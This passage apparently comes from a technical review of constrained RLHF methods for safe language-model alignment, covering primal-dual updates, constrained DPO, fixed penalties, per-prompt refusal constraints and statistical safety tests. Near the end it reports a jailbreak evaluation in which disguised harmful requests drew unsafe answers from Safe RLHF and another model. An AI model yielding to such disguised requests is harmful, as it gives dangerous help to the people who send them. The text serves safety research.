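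For ideal policies, the distance to the optimal policy and multipliers shrinks by at least a constant factor per iteration. The theorem's suggested step size is proportional to 1/√m, where m is the number of constraints, so the suggested step for ten constraints is about a third as long as for one.

A neural-network policy converges only to a neighbourhood of the optimum. Li and colleagues assume that some setting of the network's parameters meets every threshold with slack, which is again the joint condition. They also assume that every possible response has probability at least p_min, on which the size of the neighbourhood depends. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words) allows about 10^450 different 100-token responses, so p_min can be at most 10^(−450). The theorem is therefore much easier to interpret when the model chooses from a short list of responses than when it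 writes free text.

Li and colleagues illustrate the method with one prompt and two responses. The first response has a reward of 1, but a constraint limits its probability to at most 0.3, the same as its probability under the reference model. With a step size of 0.6, the standard method diverges and theirs converges.

Near the optimum, the error grows by about 2% per iteration if the policy and multiplier updates each use the other's old value. If the multiplier update uses the new policy instead, the error shrinks by about 1.5% per iteration. Updating the policy first may therefore provide part of the benefit without any prediction.

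The language-model experiment has one reward and one cost, despite the paper's title. Li and colleagues trained Alpaca-7b-reproduced on about 27,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, using the public reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. They chose step sizes large enough to make the standard method unstable. Their method met the safety constraint with a competitive reward, while the standard method ended up less safe. On test prompts, their method scored better on both helpfulness and safety.

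The training code differs from the algorithm the theorem covers. It uses ordinary PPO for the policy and applies the prediction only to the multiplier, replacing the latest slack estimate with twice that estimate minus the previous one. The experiment therefore gives more support for using prediction than for the theorem, and it does not test how several multipliers interact.

### Training directly on preferences

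Direct preference optimisation (DPO) rearranges the formula for the optimal policy to express the reward r in terms of the policy. With no constraints, this gives r = β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so a developer can fit the policy to people's comparisons without a separate reward model.

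Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, extend this to one safety cost. The difficulty is that people compare responses by helpfulness and by harm, but never by r − λc. For a fixed positive λ, however, the same formula gives

c(x, y) = (1/λ) × [r(x, y) − β log(π_λ(y | x)/π_ref(y | x))] + a term that depends only on x

The method uses an ordinary DPO model trained on the helpfulness comparisons in place of r, then trains π_λ on the harm comparisons. It trains two models, whereas Safe RLHF trains three: a reward model, a cost model and the policy.

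Their theorem covers one constraint. The algorithm returns one of the K policies produced during training, chosen at random. Its error bounds contain a term of order 1/√K plus estimation-error terms that grow with the number of possible prompt-response pairs, so the bounds are informative only for small sets of prompts and responses.

Du and colleagues trained Alpaca-7b-reproduced on PKU-SafeRLHF. Most versions kept the multiplier λ fixed at 1, 2, 3 or 4. Another started from the model trained with λ = 2 and updated λ using a public cost model. This took less than an hour of extra training and clearly improved on the fixed λ = 2. On the TruthfulQA questions, the models scored better than the other methods on helpfulness and harmlessness. On the PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts, a Safe RLHF model did better than these models, but training it needs much more memory.

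Extending this method from one cost to m is more complicated than usual because a single policy reveals only the combined score, not the individual costs. One workaround is to add the costs in order, training one model for the reward alone, a second that also includes cost 1, a third that also includes cost 2, and so on. Ten costs would require eleven language models, and changing the first multiplier would mean retraining ten of them. The formula also divides by λ, so the procedure would have to skip any constraint whose multiplier is zero.

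### Fixed penalties

Pandit and colleagues remove the multiplier updates altogether. They maximise

E[r] − λ [E[c] − d]_+

where d is the limit on the average cost and λ is a large fixed weight. Unlike an ordinary fixed weight on the cost, this penalty disappears once the policy is within the limit.

Their theorem covers one constraint and is easy to check. The best feasible policy has no penalty, so a policy that maximises the penalised objective can violate the limit only if the extra reward pays for it. If rewards lie between −R and R, the extra reward is at most 2R, so the violation is at most 2R/λ. (The published bound is R/λ, which is correct for rewards between 0 and R.)

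As with separately capped multipliers, the bound for m constraints applies to the sum of the violations, which is at most 2R/λ if each constraint has its own penalty with weight λ. The theorem does not address how to find the maximiser, which is the hard part. Near the limits, sampling noise in each batch of responses can switch each of the m penalties on or off.

Capping a Lagrangian multiplier at λ amounts to the same penalty, so Pandit and colleagues overstate the case when they write that a Lagrangian method cannot offer such a guarantee. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses one capped multiplier and tests the method on Pythia-70m, a model with only 70 million parameters.

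In 1,172 human comparisons, Pandit and colleagues' model beat Safe RLHF 54% of the time on helpfulness and 59% on harmlessness, counting ties as half a win. They changed both the cost model and the penalty, so the comparison does not show how much the fixed penalty contributed.

| Source | Constraints in the theorem | Constraints in the experiment | Trained or sampled model | Main data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
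| Huang and colleagues | m | One, in the example above | Alpaca-7b-reproduced | PKU-SafeRLHF |
| Li and colleagues | m | One | Alpaca-7b-reproduced | PKU-SafeRLHF |
| Du and colleagues | One | One | Alpaca-7b-reproduced | PKU-SafeRLHF, TruthfulQA |
| Pandit and colleagues | One | One | Same training setup as Safe RLHF | Their own labelled prompts |

### When a rare harm shares the budget

A constraint on the average cost limits harm across all prompts, but it can still allow a high rate of harm on rare ones. Suppose that 1% of risky prompts concern a rare kind of harm, and that the reference model answers half of all risky prompts harmfully and refuses the rest. A harmful answer earns 0.2 more reward than a refusal on the common prompts and 0.8 more on the rare ones. With β = 0.1 and a limit of 2% harmful answers overall, the optimal multiplier is about 0.64. The model then answers 1.2% of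 the common prompts and 83% of the rare ones harmfully.

This is the correct solution to the problem as stated, so better convergence would not help. The designer would have to cut the shared limit to 0.025%, making it 80 times stricter, to bring the rare category down to 2%. If each category has its own 2% limit, the penalties per harmful answer are 0.59 for the common category and 1.19 for the rare one.

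But separate limits need more data. If the rare category makes up 1% of risky prompts, a batch of 128 contains none of them 28% of the time, so there is often no data for updating that category's multiplier. Estimating a harm rate of 2% with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 200 prompts from the category, or 20,000 from the mixture. Sampling the rare category more often solves this, but only for categories that someone has listed.

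*Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) avoids the need for a list by imposing the constraint on every prompt. In its safety task, the probability of a refusal has to be high for each harmful prompt and low for each harmless one. Each training example has its own multiplier, like the state-dependent multipliers for robots. The paper states the problem for m constraint functions but sets m = 1 in the derivation "for notational conciseness".

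A neural network may be unable to satisfy thousands of constraints at once, so one version of the method loosens individual constraints, with a penalty quadratic in the amount of loosening. Because the problem is not convex in the network's parameters, the method also adds a quadratic penalty to the Lagrangian, which can close the duality gap in some nonconvex problems.

The experiments fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Llama model with supervised learning instead of reinforcement learning. Among the 5% of test examples with the largest violations, the average violation was 0.09 with constraints on each prompt and 0.31 with a constraint on the average. The model trained with per-prompt constraints refused all the held-out harmful prompts and lost 5% on a measure of general helpfulness. Models trained with average constraints or the baseline methods lost 9% at the same refusal rate. In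 a separate task on ranking search results, tightening the average constraint did not remove the large violations, much as in the example above.

These constraints apply to the training prompts, and Hounie and colleagues show only by experiment that the benefits carry over to new prompts. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) presents a method that trains a model under a deliberately strict cost limit and then tests the finished model statistically. The method provably keeps the probability of returning an unsafe model at or below a level the user chooses. The experiments cover three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters.

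Such a test extends well to several harms. If a model must pass a separate test on fresh data for each of m harm categories, a model that is unsafe in one category is accepted only if it passes that category's test. The probability of accepting an unsafe model therefore stays at the chosen level for any m. However, a safe model becomes more likely to fail by chance as m grows, because it must pass every test.

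Even then, the test's guarantee covers only the average learned cost over prompts like those in the test set, and attackers choose other prompts. Pandit and colleagues tried 120 new jailbreak prompts, which disguise harmful requests as innocent ones. The Safe RLHF model gave unsafe answers to 98 of them and their own model to 14, but the classifier that judged the answers had also supplied their model's training signal.
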